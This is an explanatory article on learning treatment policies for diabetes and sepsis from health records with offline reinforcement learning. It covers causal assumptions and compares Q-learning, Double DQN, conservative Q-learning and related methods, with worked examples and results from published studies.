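# Safety and reliability of reinforcement learning for treatment decisions learned from electronic health records

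## What does it mean to learn a treatment policy from health records?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, where each choice changes the situation for the next. In medicine, it produces a policy, which is a rule that gives a treatment, or a probability for each treatment, for every state a patient may be in. A program can learn such a rule from electronic health records because they list what clinicians measured, what they prescribed and what happened afterwards. It can search many thousands of records for the pattern of prescribing that went with the best outcomes. Determining whether that pattern would bring about those outcomes if doctors adopted it is much harder.

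Type 2 diabetes is a good running example. A patient visits a clinic every few months. At each visit, the doctor checks the patient's HbA1c (a blood test that reflects average blood glucose over the previous two or three months), weight, blood pressure and kidney function, then keeps the prescription, adds a drug or changes one. The long-term aim is to prevent heart attacks, kidney failure and blindness without causing hypoglycaemia, a dangerous fall in blood glucose that some of the drugs can bring on.

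### The clinic visit as a decision process

Sun, Bee and colleagues (2021), in *Effective Treatment Recommendations for Type 2 Diabetes Management Using Reinforcement Learning*, put this routine into mathematical form, using a Singapore registry of 189,520 patients and about 6.4 million outpatient visits. The *state* $S_t$ describes the patient at visit $t$, in their case with 49 numbers covering demographics, medical history, laboratory results, physical measurements and previous drugs. The *action* $A_t$ is the treatment decision. They listed thirteen actions for blood glucose, including "no prescription change", raising or lowering a dose, adding metformin or a drug from another class, and moving to insulin.

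The *reward* $R_t$ is the number the program has to maximise. Sun and colleagues gave +1 if the next HbA1c was below 7% and −1 if it was above, took off 2 for an episode of hypoglycaemia, and at the patient's last recorded visit added 4 if no complication or death had occurred or took off 4 if one had. A *trajectory* is one patient's whole sequence of states, actions and rewards. To score a trajectory, the program adds up the rewards and shrinks the later ones by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

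$$G = R_1 + \gamma R_2 + \gamma^2 R_3 + \dots = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1} R_t$$

An invented patient has three recorded decisions, scored with the Singapore group's discount factor of 0.9. At the first visit, HbA1c is 8.4% on metformin and the doctor changes nothing. The next reading is 8.1%, for a reward of −1. The doctor then adds an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that makes the kidneys pass more glucose into the urine, and HbA1c falls to 6.8%, for a reward of +1. The doctor does not change the third prescription, and at the last recorded visit the patient has an HbA1c of 6.7% and no complications, for a reward of 1 + 4 = 5. The total is −1 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 3.95. If the doctor had instead added a sulfonylurea at the second visit and an episode of hypoglycaemia had followed, the second reward would have been −1 and the total 2.15, all else being equal.

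The discount factor determines how far ahead the program plans. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the effective horizon as $1/(1-\gamma)$ decisions. When $\gamma$ is 0.9, that is ten visits, or two and a half years for a patient who comes every three months. An event ten years away, after forty visits, gets about 1.5% of the weight it would have today. A factor closer to 1 looks further ahead, but the total discounted reward then varies more from patient to patient and is harder to estimate.

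A policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of choosing treatment $a$ in state $s$. The doctors whose decisions fill the records had a policy too, though nobody wrote it down; this is the clinician policy, $b(a \mid s)$. The value of a policy is the average total $G$ that patients would collect under it. Closely related is the Q-value, the expected total if the doctor gives treatment $a$ now and follows policy $\pi$ from then on:

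$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\,G \mid S_1 = s,\; A_1 = a\,\right]$$

The best treatment is the one with the highest Q-value under the best policy, so most learning algorithms estimate Q-values.

Researchers can choose different states, actions and rewards for the same disease. *Personalized Multimorbidity Management for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes Using Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Ryzhov and colleagues, 2020) studied 16,665 patients in New York and defined the problem differently from the Singapore group. Its actions for blood glucose were nine drug classes and combinations of them, rather than changes to the existing prescription, and its reward was the fall in HbA1c from one visit to the next. "Optimal" therefore always means optimal for a particular formulation, and two sound algorithms can recommend different drugs for the same patient because they solve different problems.

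### The Markov assumption and the partial record

Most reinforcement learning relies on the *Markov assumption*: given the current state and action, the earlier history adds nothing to the prediction of the reward and the next state. In symbols, with $H_t$ standing for everything recorded up to visit $t$ before the doctor's choice,

$$P(S_{t+1}, R_t \mid H_t, A_t) = P(S_{t+1}, R_t \mid S_t, A_t)$$

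Two patients on metformin may both have an HbA1c of 7.8% today, though one has come down from 9.5% since the spring and the other has risen from 6.9%. If the state contains only today's values, the program treats them as the same patient, although most doctors would not. *Constructing Dynamic Treatment Regimes in Infinite-Horizon Settings* (2014) says that Markov assumptions look unrealistic in many studies of chronic disease, but uses them as a guide to what the state should contain. The usual fix is to add some history to the state. Zheng and colleagues included six months of laboratory values and prescriptions, and the number of days since the previous visit and since the first. A state that holds the entire history always satisfies the Markov assumption, as Gazi and colleagues point out, but it is usually far too large to learn from, since hardly any two patients share a history.

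Adding more history cannot supply facts that nobody recorded. This is called a partially observed decision process, in which the patient's true condition changes without being directly observed and the program has only incomplete, noisy readings of it. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, adds that clinicians' behaviour affects those readings, since a test result exists only if someone ordered the test. The action column may also be incomplete, showing that a doctor ordered a drug but not whether the patient received it.

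### Two lines of descent

Statisticians came to this problem through occupational medicine. James Robins, a physician, testified in workers' compensation cases, where lawyers regularly asked him whether a chemical had more probably than not caused a worker's illness. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, recount that he took biostatistics courses to find an answer and learned that the field had excluded the question from formal discussion. In 1982 he turned to treatments and exposures that change over time, partly because he had adjusted patients' treatment himself as their test results came in.

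His 1986 paper, *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, showed that standard analyses can understate the harm of a workplace exposure, whether or not the analyst adjusts for leaving work. Workers who fall ill tend to leave the factory, which ends their exposure, so those with long exposure tend to be the ones healthy enough to stay. When Robins reanalysed a cohort of copper smelter workers, he found that arsenic raised deaths from lung cancer and from all causes, an effect that the standard methods had missed.

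Diabetes care contains the same trap. HbA1c at the second visit depends on the first drug, and it also drives the choice of the second. An analyst who ignores it will find that the second drug goes to the sicker patients and looks worse than it is. If the analyst simply holds it fixed, the comparison loses whatever benefit the first drug produced by lowering HbA1c. Robins's answer, the *g-formula*, takes the steps in order. For two treatments $a_1$ and $a_2$, with $L$ the measurement between them and $Y$ the final outcome,

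$$\mathbb{E}[Y(a_1,a_2)] = \sum_{l} \mathbb{E}[Y \mid a_1, l, a_2]\; P(l \mid a_1)$$

Suppose that everyone starts on metformin and 40% still have high glucose at the second visit. Doctors add a second drug for 80% of those patients and for 10% of the others. Among the patients who get it, 60% of the high-glucose group and 90% of the others are on target a year later. The overall success rate among patients who took the second drug is 65%, because most of them had high glucose. The g-formula instead weights the two groups by their shares of all patients on metformin, which gives 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 90% = 78%. That is the success rate to expect if every patient had received the second drug, provided that glucose was the only factor that influenced both the doctors' choice and the outcome.

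Researchers next moved from fixed sequences of treatment to rules. A *dynamic treatment regime* is a set of rules, one for each decision point, that choose treatment from the patient's history so far. Murphy (2003), in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, took her example from Fast Track, a trial of a programme to prevent conduct disorders in children. Each semester a counsellor scored how well the family was functioning, and the rule assigned 16 home visits for a score of 8 or less, 8 for a score from 9 to 16, and 4 for anything higher. The trial's designers had little guidance in choosing those cut-offs. Murphy showed how to estimate good rules from data by working backwards. Her method first finds the best final decision for every possible history, then the best decision before it, assuming the best final decision will follow, and so on back to the first.

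The cleanest data for learning a treatment policy come from a *sequential multiple assignment randomised trial*, in which researchers randomise the same patient again at later stages. *Time-varying SMART design and data analysis methods for evaluating adaptive intervention effects* credits the design to Murphy, who built on work by Lavori and Dawson, and cites large trials in schizophrenia and depression as examples. *Adaptive randomization methods for sequential multiple assignment randomized trials* describes a cancer-pain trial in which researchers first randomised patients to either five sessions of coping-skills training or one. They classed patients whose pain had fallen by 30% as responders, then randomised patients again between two options that depended on the first treatment and the response. Robins interpreted observational records as an imitation of such a trial. Richardson and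 Rotnitzky explain that if the records contain everything that guided the doctors, the only remaining difference is that the analyst has to estimate the treatment probabilities, whereas a trial's designers set them.

Reinforcement learning developed in computer science and starts instead from a program, or agent, that acts in an environment, observes the reward and adjusts. Its central equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, expresses the same backward reasoning, and Murphy noted in 2003 that her recursion was a finite-time version of it. Q-learning started in reinforcement learning, but statisticians now use it too. *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) teaches it as a standard statistical method, fitted by ordinary regression one stage at a time. Statisticians still tend to work with a few decision points, the full history and explicit causal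 assumptions. Computer scientists favour long sequences, a compact state and large neural networks, and have often left the causal assumptions unstated, perhaps because an agent that can act for itself has less need of them.

### Learning without trying things out

A reinforcement learning program that plays a game learns by *exploration*, which means trying actions of uncertain value to find out what they do. Gazi and colleagues cite a program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo after training in simulation, where crashes harm no one. If such a program overrates a manoeuvre, it tries the manoeuvre, loses time and corrects the estimate. No clinic could let a program experiment with insulin doses this way, and no simulator of a diabetic patient comes close to the fidelity of a racing game. Researchers therefore use *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the program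 learns from a fixed set of records and never tries a treatment. If it overrates a drug that doctors almost never gave to patients with failing kidneys, it gets no new results that could correct the estimate.

Disagreement among doctors takes the place of exploration. One doctor adds a second drug at an HbA1c of 7.5% while another waits for 8%, and the difference lets an analyst compare the two approaches in similar patients. Drug treatment seldom allows real exploration, but it remains possible even in chronic disease when the action is harmless enough. For example, HeartSteps, a phone-based programme that Gazi and colleagues describe, has used reinforcement learning to decide when to send walking suggestions to adults with hypertension.

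Much of the best-known medical work uses intensive-care records, often from patients with sepsis. Intensive care suits the method because monitors and laboratories produce readings around the clock, nurses log the drugs they give, and death or discharge usually closes the record within days or weeks. Diabetes care has none of these advantages. The outcomes that matter most arrive years after the decisions that led to them, often after the patient has moved away or the database has ended, so designers use HbA1c as a stand-in. Sun and colleagues could follow patients for six years at most, and in New York the median follow-up was 2.6 years.

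Visits are irregular as well. Wang and Tom's tutorial assumes that all patients share the same decision times and that nobody dies or drops out, which is reasonable for a trial but unrealistic for a clinic. In Zheng and colleagues' study, patients had a median of 12 encounters each but an average of about 77, so the half seen less often supplied at most 8% of the data. Patients also control whether they take their treatment between visits. Some never fill the prescription and others stop when they feel well, so prescribing records show at best what happens when a doctor prescribes a drug to people with those habits.

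### Three assumptions behind every what-if answer

To ask how patients would fare under a new policy is to ask about outcomes that mostly never happened. Statisticians write $Y(a_1,\dots,a_T)$ for the outcome a patient would have had under the treatment sequence $a_1,\dots,a_T$, whatever the doctors actually prescribed. Each record reveals one of these potential outcomes and leaves the rest blank. Three assumptions allow an analyst to fill in the blanks, on average, from other patients. (A further condition, that one patient's treatment does not alter another's outcome, is safe enough for diabetes drugs, though not for vaccines.)

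*Consistency* ties the record to the hypothetical. If a patient actually received the sequence in question, the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for that sequence:

$$\text{if } (A_1,\dots,A_T) = (a_1,\dots,a_T), \text{ then } Y = Y(a_1,\dots,a_T)$$

The same must hold for every measurement along the way. This requires each action to correspond to one reasonably well-defined treatment. In the Singapore model, "increase drug dosage" covers metformin and two kinds of insulin. These are different interventions with different risks, and averaging over them doesn't give precise information about any one of them.

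*Support*, which statisticians call positivity, requires that the records contain patients who received what the new policy recommends. For every history $h$ that patients can reach under the new policy,

$$\text{if } \pi(a \mid h) > 0, \text{ then } b(a \mid h) > 0$$

Wang and Tom state a stricter version, in which every available treatment must have some chance of being chosen after every history that occurs. Murphy required only that the treatment patterns of the regime under study can occur in the data, and called this "eminently sensible". It is demanding in practice, because thirteen actions at each of twelve visits make about 23 trillion possible sequences, and the Singapore registry has fewer than 200,000 patients. The Markov assumption helps by letting the analyst pool patients who are in the same state but have different pasts. A regression model helps further by extrapolating,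 but the answer then depends on the model being right where there are few patients to check it against.

The third assumption is that there are *no unrecorded common causes* of treatment and outcome at any step. Among patients with the same recorded history, the doctor's choice must be unrelated to how those patients would have fared under each option:

$$A_t \perp\!\!\!\perp \{\text{all potential outcomes}\} \mid H_t \quad \text{for every } t$$

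This assumption is also called sequential randomisation, sequential ignorability or no unmeasured confounding. It can hold even if doctors give a drug more often to sicker patients, as long as the record shows how sick they are. It fails when a doctor avoids a sulfonylurea because a patient lives alone and skips meals, but records none of this. Murphy, van der Laan and Robins (2001), in *Marginal mean models for dynamic regimes*, distinguished planned selection, which comes from treatment rules, from unplanned selection, which comes from staff judgement. Routine records contain a great deal of unplanned selection.

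The third assumption holds by design in a sequentially randomised trial because randomisation balances unmeasured factors as well as measured ones, as Hernán and Robins explain in their textbook *Causal Inference* (2024). Statistical adjustment of records balances only the measured factors. Zhao warns against thinking that a good Markov model guarantees the assumption, since a state can predict the next HbA1c very well and still omit what influenced the doctor's decision. An analyst can examine support by counting similar patients who received each treatment. But no statistical test exists for consistency or the absence of unrecorded common causes, as *Deep Bayesian Estimation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes with a Long Follow-up Time* (2021) acknowledges, so the case for them has to come from people who know how the clinic works and how its staff fill in the record.

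## How do Q-learning, Double DQN and cautious offline methods differ?

Even when the three assumptions hold well enough, an algorithm has to estimate Q-values from the records. Algorithms differ in how they estimate the value of later decisions and in how they handle treatments that rarely appear in the records. How they handle these rare treatments probably matters most for safety.

### Working backwards with regression

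Regression Q-learning, the version that statisticians use, follows Murphy's backward order. With $K$ decision points, the analyst starts at the last one and regresses the final reward on the history and the treatment, which gives $\hat Q_K(h,a)$. For each earlier stage the analyst builds a *pseudo-outcome*, which is the reward at that stage plus the estimated value of deciding well from then on:

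$$\tilde Y_k = R_k + \max_{a} \hat Q_{k+1}(H_{k+1}, a), \qquad k = K-1, \dots, 1$$

Regressing $\tilde Y_k$ on $H_k$ and $A_k$ gives $\hat Q_k$, and the rule at stage $k$ is to choose the treatment with the highest $\hat Q_k$.

Take an invented two-stage example. Patients start on one of two first drugs, and six months later the doctor either adds a second drug ($a=1$) or does not ($a=0$). The final reward is a score that rises with good glucose control and falls with hypoglycaemia. With $x$ for the percentage points by which HbA1c exceeds 7%, suppose the last-stage regression gives

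$$\hat Q_2(x,a) = 1.0 - 0.4x + a\,(0.5x - 0.3)$$

The second drug helps when $0.5x$ is greater than 0.3, that is, when HbA1c is above 7.6%. For a patient at 8.4%, the estimate is 0.44 without the drug and 0.84 with it. The analyst uses 0.84 in the first-stage analysis even if the doctor did not prescribe the second drug, because the aim is to judge the first drug assuming a good decision follows it. A doctor can read the resulting rule and challenge it. But if the regression at the last stage is badly specified, its error affects every earlier stage.

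### From a table to a neural network

A separate regression for each visit becomes unworkable when patients have dozens of visits and the history grows at each one. The version of Q-learning from computer science relies on the Markov assumption to share one set of Q-values across all visits. In its simplest form the program keeps a table with a row for each state and a column for each treatment. It then goes through the records one transition at a time. For a patient in state $s$ who received treatment $a$, earned reward $r$ and moved to state $s'$, the update is

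$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\,\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

The sum $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is the *target*, and the step size $\eta$ sets how far the entry moves towards it. If the entry is 1.0, the reward is +1, the best entry in the next row is 3.0 and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the target is 3.7. With a step size of 0.1, the entry rises to 1.27. The program sweeps through the records until the entries barely change. Each update uses one estimate to correct another, which is called *bootstrapping*, so errors can spread from row to row.

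Another problem is easier to see in the table than in larger models. If no doctor ever gave a certain treatment in a certain state, the program never updates that entry. Suppose every entry starts at 0 and the treatments that doctors did use in that state end up with values of −1 or −2, as they might in very sick patients. The untried treatment, still at 0, then has the highest value in the row, so the policy recommends it.

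Tables soon become too large. Cutting each of the 49 numbers in Sun and colleagues' patient state into just "high" and "low" would produce about 560 trillion rows. A *deep Q-network*, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the patient's state and puts out one Q-value per treatment. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to shrink the squared gap between $Q(s,a;\theta)$ and the target

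$$y^{\text{DQN}} = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$$

Here $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights, called the *target network*. The program refreshes it only every few thousand steps, so the target does not change with every update. DQN also keeps a store of past transitions and samples from it at random. In offline learning, the patient records serve as that store.

### Why the highest estimate is usually too high

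Taking the maximum in the target biases it upward. Suppose three treatments each have a true value of 0, and the program's estimates have independent errors from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Each estimate is correct on average, but the expected value of the highest one is $3/(2\sqrt{\pi})$, or about 0.85, because the maximum selects the treatment with the highest error. With thirteen equally good treatments, the number in the Singapore model, the expected maximum is about 1.67.

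*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that overestimation can occur even when the errors are not normal or independent. If $m$ actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values average zero across the actions but have a mean square of $C$, the highest estimate must exceed the true value by at least $\sqrt{C/(m-1)}$. The errors can come from any source, including a network that is too inflexible to fit the data or one that fits the sampled points perfectly but is inaccurate between them.

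Bootstrapping then compounds the bias. If the maximum were 0.85 too high at every visit, a Q-value would be too high by an amount $B$ that satisfies $B = \gamma(0.85 + B)$. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, $B$ is 7.65, nine times the error at a single visit. Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that if all Q-values were too high by the same amount, their order would not change and the policy would be no worse. In practice the error is larger for some treatments and states than for others, so overestimation can change which treatment the policy chooses.

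Their remedy is to let one set of estimates choose the treatment and another set score it. In the example with three treatments, suppose the first set has errors of 0.9, −0.4 and 0.2. It selects the first treatment. A second set with independent errors is just as likely to put that treatment below 0 as above it, so the expected score is 0, which is correct. *Double DQN* approximates this with the two networks that DQN already has:

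$$y^{\text{Double}} = r + \gamma\, Q\big(s',\, \arg\max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta);\ \theta^-\big)$$

In Double DQN, the current network selects the next treatment and the target network estimates its value. On Atari video games, van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN's value estimates were far above the scores its policies earned, and that in some games performance fell when the overestimation began. Double DQN's estimates were much more accurate and its scores were higher. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, ranks the change among the most important improvements to DQN.

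The two networks in Double DQN are not independent, because one is an older copy of the other. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) reports that Double DQN only partly corrects overestimation. Training two separate Q-functions, each supplying targets for the other, reduced overestimation further and gave better overall results than Double DQN across 57 Atari games.

### Why Double DQN still fails on fixed records

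Using one network to choose a treatment and another to score it removes the bias that comes from random error, but does little about errors both networks share. Doctors avoid metformin in patients whose kidneys are failing, so the records contain many patients with healthy kidneys who did well on it and almost none with kidney failure. A neural network still outputs a value for metformin in kidney failure, and may extrapolate from the good results in patients with healthy kidneys. Suppose the true value is −2 and the current network's estimate is +1.5. The target network learned from the same records, so it will probably give a similar estimate and appear to confirm the wrong choice.

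The error stays because there are no new results to correct it. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) explains that training fits Q-values only for treatments in the records, but the targets use values for whatever treatments the learned policy selects. Because the policy selects treatments with high Q-values, it tends to select those whose values are high by mistake. A larger database from the same clinics would not help if doctors there all follow the same rule about metformin.

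*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) tested existing algorithms on Atari games, training them on recordings of a single policy. The algorithms played worse than the policy that had made the recordings. The medical equivalent would be a program that learns from thousands of doctors' decisions and then treats patients worse than those doctors did.

### Lowering the value of unfamiliar treatments

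Conservative Q-learning, or CQL, adds a penalty to the usual training error. With $b$ for the clinician policy and $y$ for the target, the version that Kumar and colleagues tested most widely minimises

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log \sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a \sim b(\cdot \mid s)}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(y - Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

The logarithm of the summed exponentials is a smooth approximation of the highest Q-value in the state, so training pushes down the highest values and pushes up the values of the treatments that doctors chose. The weight $\alpha$ sets how strongly it does this.

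For example, suppose three treatments have Q-values of 2.0, 1.5 and 4.0, and doctors gave the first to 70% of patients in that state, the second to 30% and the third to nobody. The term in the large brackets is 4.20 − 1.85 = 2.35. Its slope is −0.59 for the first value, −0.23 for the second and 0.82 for the third, so minimizing it raises the first two values and lowers the third. The second term of the formula keeps the first two values close to what happened to real patients. No patient in that state received the third treatment, so its value keeps falling until the policy stops recommending it.

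For a closely related penalty, Kumar and colleagues proved that if $\alpha$ is large enough, the estimated value of the learned policy is, with high probability, no higher than its true value. The guarantee covers the policy's average value in each state, but the estimate for a single common treatment may still be too high. In their formula, the penalty at a visit where the policy always recommends one treatment is $\alpha(1/b - 1)$, where $b$ is the share of doctors who chose that treatment. The penalty is $\alpha$ if half the doctors chose it and $19\alpha$ if 5% did.

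The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) notes that CQL tends to underestimate values too much. In diabetes care, this could mean that the program never recommends a good new drug because few doctors had started prescribing it when the records ended.

### Staying with what doctors did

*Batch-constrained Q-learning* (BCQ) leaves the Q-values alone and restricts the choice. The program first estimates the clinician policy, then considers only treatments that doctors chose often enough in similar patients. Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, write the rule as

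$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a\,:\,b(a \mid s)\,\ge\,\kappa} Q(s,a)$$

where $\kappa$ is a threshold that they set by validation. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018), which introduced the method, proved that a tabular version does at least as well as the policy behind the data, provided that each action in each state always has the same result. Patients do not meet that condition, so in medicine the result is a reason for hope and no more.

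The threshold is hard to set when doctors choose one action far more often than the others. In one Singapore dataset, doctors made no change at 64% of visits, so the other twelve actions averaged 3% each. A 5% threshold applied to those averages would rule out most of the twelve. Some drugs would pass in particular groups of patients, but only if the model of the clinician policy identified those groups correctly.

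*Implicit Q-learning* (IQL) goes further and never asks for the value of a treatment that a patient did not receive. It fits a state value $V(s)$ to the Q-values of the recorded treatments, using a lopsided squared error:

$$L(u) = \big|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)\big|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

When $\tau$ is 0.5, $V(s)$ is the average value of the doctors' choices. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V(s)$ moves towards the value of the best treatment they used. If doctors split evenly between treatments worth 1 and 3, $V(s)$ is 2.0 at $\tau = 0.5$ and 2.8 at $\tau = 0.9$. The target for the Q-values is $r + \gamma V(s')$, with no maximum over estimated values. To obtain a policy, the program imitates the doctors' recorded choices but gives more weight to those with a Q-value above $V(s)$.

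*Behaviour cloning*, the simplest way to stay close to what doctors did, trains a model to predict the doctor's choice from the patient's state and ignores the rewards. Its policy should do about as well as the average doctor in the records, perhaps slightly better where it smooths out erratic decisions, so it is the baseline that any other learned policy has to beat. Kumar and colleagues reported that on several datasets of human demonstrations, none of the earlier offline methods they tested outperformed behaviour cloning, though CQL did.

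### Penalising uncertainty in a model of the patient

A program can also learn a model of how patients change, then plan treatment inside the model. The danger is that the policy will exploit the model's mistakes. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *POLAR*, built a method of this kind for dynamic treatment regimes. It uses the patient's full history and a separate model for each stage, so it does not need the Markov assumption. The program first estimates how the history and treatment determine the next state. It then computes a bound, $\Gamma_k(h,a)$, on how far that estimate may be from the truth, and subtracts a multiple of it from the expected reward:

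$$\tilde r_k(h,a) = \hat r_k(h,a) - c\,\Gamma_k(h,a)$$

Finally, it starts with a policy that picks every treatment with equal probability, then repeatedly shifts probability towards treatments with higher Q-values under the penalised rewards.

In the simplest case, where patients fall into separate groups, the penalty $\Gamma$ is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of patients in the group who received the treatment. A treatment seen in 4 patients carries five times the penalty of one seen in 100. For models in which the next state depends linearly on known features, Zhang and colleagues proved that the gap between the learned policy and the best one shrinks as records accumulate. The number of patients needed for a given accuracy grows with the fourth power of the number of stages, so doubling the stages requires about sixteen times as many patients. The proof requires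 the records to cover what the best policy would do, but not every treatment in every kind of patient.

POLAR was tested on simulated patients who each needed three decisions between two treatments. The simulated doctors chose the better treatment 95%, 75% or 55% of the time. At 75% and with 200 patients, POLAR did best with the penalty setting $c$ at 50. With no penalty it did worse because the policy exploited gaps in the data. With $c$ at 100 it did worse because the policy gave up reward to avoid uncertainty. When doctors were right 95% of the time, the worse treatment was rare and a penalty helped at every sample size. At 55%, both treatments were common, and small penalties or none worked best.

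POLAR outperformed Double DQN and regression Q-learning in small samples. Double DQN hardly improved with more data, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the fact that it does not use patient history. That may not be the whole reason, since each simulated patient's next state depended only on the current state, the treatment and the stage.

### Head-to-head comparisons

Nambiar, Ghosh and colleagues (2023) report in *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Treatment Optimization Applications* that most of the early treatment studies used Double DQN or a close relative. They compared Double DQN with CQL on records of 1.3 million visits by 71,863 people with type 2 diabetes in Singapore. The thirteen actions resembled those of Sun and colleagues. The reward gave 1 point for an HbA1c of 7% or less at the next visit, and subtracted 2 for hypoglycaemia and 4 for a complication or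 death. The team randomly split the patients into training, validation and test sets three times. They estimated each policy's value with weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose recorded care matches the new policy.

| Policy | Agreement with doctors | Estimated value (± SD over three splits) | Treatment stepped up when HbA1c was above 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 100% | −6.74 ± 3.55 | 40.3% |
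| Double DQN | 1.5% | −3.06 ± 1.58 | 97.5% |
| CQL, $\alpha = 1.0$ | 62.5% | 3.65 ± 0.98 | 37.8% |
| CQL, $\alpha = 0.1$ | 50.7% | 5.53 ± 1.02 | 57.5% |
| CQL, actions resampled to equal frequency | 41.3% | 5.72 ± 0.39 | 76.1% |

As the theory predicts, Double DQN disagreed with doctors at almost every visit and recommended more treatment for nearly everyone above target. The study's safety rules prohibited starting an SGLT2 inhibitor in patients with reduced kidney function. Double DQN broke this rule at about one in eight of the visits where it applied, compared with 0.4% for CQL with $\alpha$ at 1.0.

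The evidence that CQL would improve patients' health is much weaker. CQL agreed with doctors 62.5% of the time, but always recommending "no change" would have agreed slightly more often, because doctors made no change at 64% of visits. With $\alpha$ at 1.0, CQL also stepped up treatment slightly less often than the doctors, who left the prescription unchanged at half of the visits where HbA1c was above target. Nambiar and colleagues suspected that many of those decisions reflected lack of time or expertise. A method that stays close to the recorded decisions copies the poor ones as well as the good ones.

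The value estimates are also unreliable. The doctors' own score varied by 3.55 across the three splits, though their behaviour was the same. Patients averaged 18 visits, and hardly any can have received the care Double DQN recommended at every visit, so its score depends on very few people. Nambiar and colleagues also used the same measure to select the best version of each algorithm. They did not include behaviour cloning.

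Lowering $\alpha$ or resampling the training records so that rare actions appear more often can make CQL less conservative. In one study, both changes raised the estimated value and the share of patients whose treatment was stepped up. Full resampling multiplied the frequency of the rarest action by 776, but only by copying roughly 130 visits (about 0.01% of the total), which added no new patients. Agreement with the study's safety rule against starting a sulfonylurea after age 70 also fell, from 98.7% to 93.1%.

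The same study covered 18,923 intensive-care stays for sepsis. The treatment options were 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure), and the reward was 1 for survival and −1 for death. CQL scored 0.175 and the doctors scored 0.095. The main sepsis results leave out Double DQN, so they do not show whether CQL's advantage over that method extends beyond diabetes.

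Zhang and colleagues compared POLAR with regression Q-learning and Double DQN on the first three decisions for 16,265 sepsis patients. POLAR with $c$ set to 20 had the highest estimated value, but these estimates also come from importance sampling and have the same weaknesses. Double DQN recommended nearly the same mix of doses at all three stages, while doctors gave more vasopressor over time.

Simulated patients let researchers run each policy and observe the outcome. *MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests many algorithms under one protocol. The researchers used intensive-care records to build a separate simulator for each of 110 sepsis patients, combining physiological equations with a neural network. MedGym can simulate any interval between decisions, whereas earlier benchmarks such as EpiCare use fixed time steps. The offline test compared DQN, CQL and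 a "guarded" CQL, which adds a further penalty for combinations of state and treatment far from the centre of the data. The outcome was the SOFA score at 96 hours in ten patients held out for testing. SOFA measures organ failure, and lower scores are better.

When the algorithms learned from the pooled data of the 100 other patients, the average final score (lower is better) was 9.34 for DQN, 6.98 for CQL and 7.06 for guarded CQL. This test is the closest the benchmark comes to treating a new patient, and its results support caution in general but not the extra guard. When each policy learned from data on the same patient it would treat, the scores were 7.81, 6.55 and 5.82. The policy that had produced the data scored 5.16, better than all three offline methods. DQN also departed most from the data, and guarded CQL least.

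The benchmark's data came from reinforcement learning policies that Wang and colleagues had already trained on each simulator, with small random changes to the doses. Real hospital records come from many doctors of varying skill, which leaves more room to improve on the recorded treatment but also adds sources of error. The offline test did not include Double DQN, BCQ, IQL or behaviour cloning, so there is still no single comparison of all the main methods on the same patients.

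Caution does not always win, either. Qin and colleagues trained five algorithms on 10,000 synthetic patients with five treatments and measured the average total reward:

| Algorithm | Average total reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ | 37.7 | 11.0 |
| Fitted Q-learning with a neural network | 37.5 | 11.6 |
| Double DQN | 36.7 | 11.6 |
| DQN | 36.7 | 11.0 |
| CQL | 16.3 | 36.6 |

The 95% interval for BCQ ran from 35.3 to 39.5, which includes the score of every other method except CQL. Double DQN did no better than plain DQN. A likely explanation is that the synthetic doctors used all five treatments often enough for ordinary methods to learn their effects, while CQL's penalty was too heavy for the data. The test is flawed because Qin and colleagues scored the policies in a simulator that they had trained on the same synthetic records. Still, the result shows that choosing a conservative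 algorithm does not guarantee a good policy, and that its penalty needs tuning for each dataset.

### When plain regression is the better choice

Regression Q-learning suits problems with two or three decision points, a handful of treatments and plenty of patients on each. Data from a sequentially randomised trial fit this description because the design ensures that every option appears. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, regression Q-learning improved steadily and had caught up with POLAR by 100,000 patients. Where the two perform equally well, regression has the advantage that an analyst can check its fit at each stage and a doctor can see which measurements drive the recommendation. Regression also overestimates, because it takes a maximum at each stage, but the bias is small when the estimates are precise. For two equally good treatments whose estimates are independent and have standard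 errors of 0.1, the bias is about 0.06.

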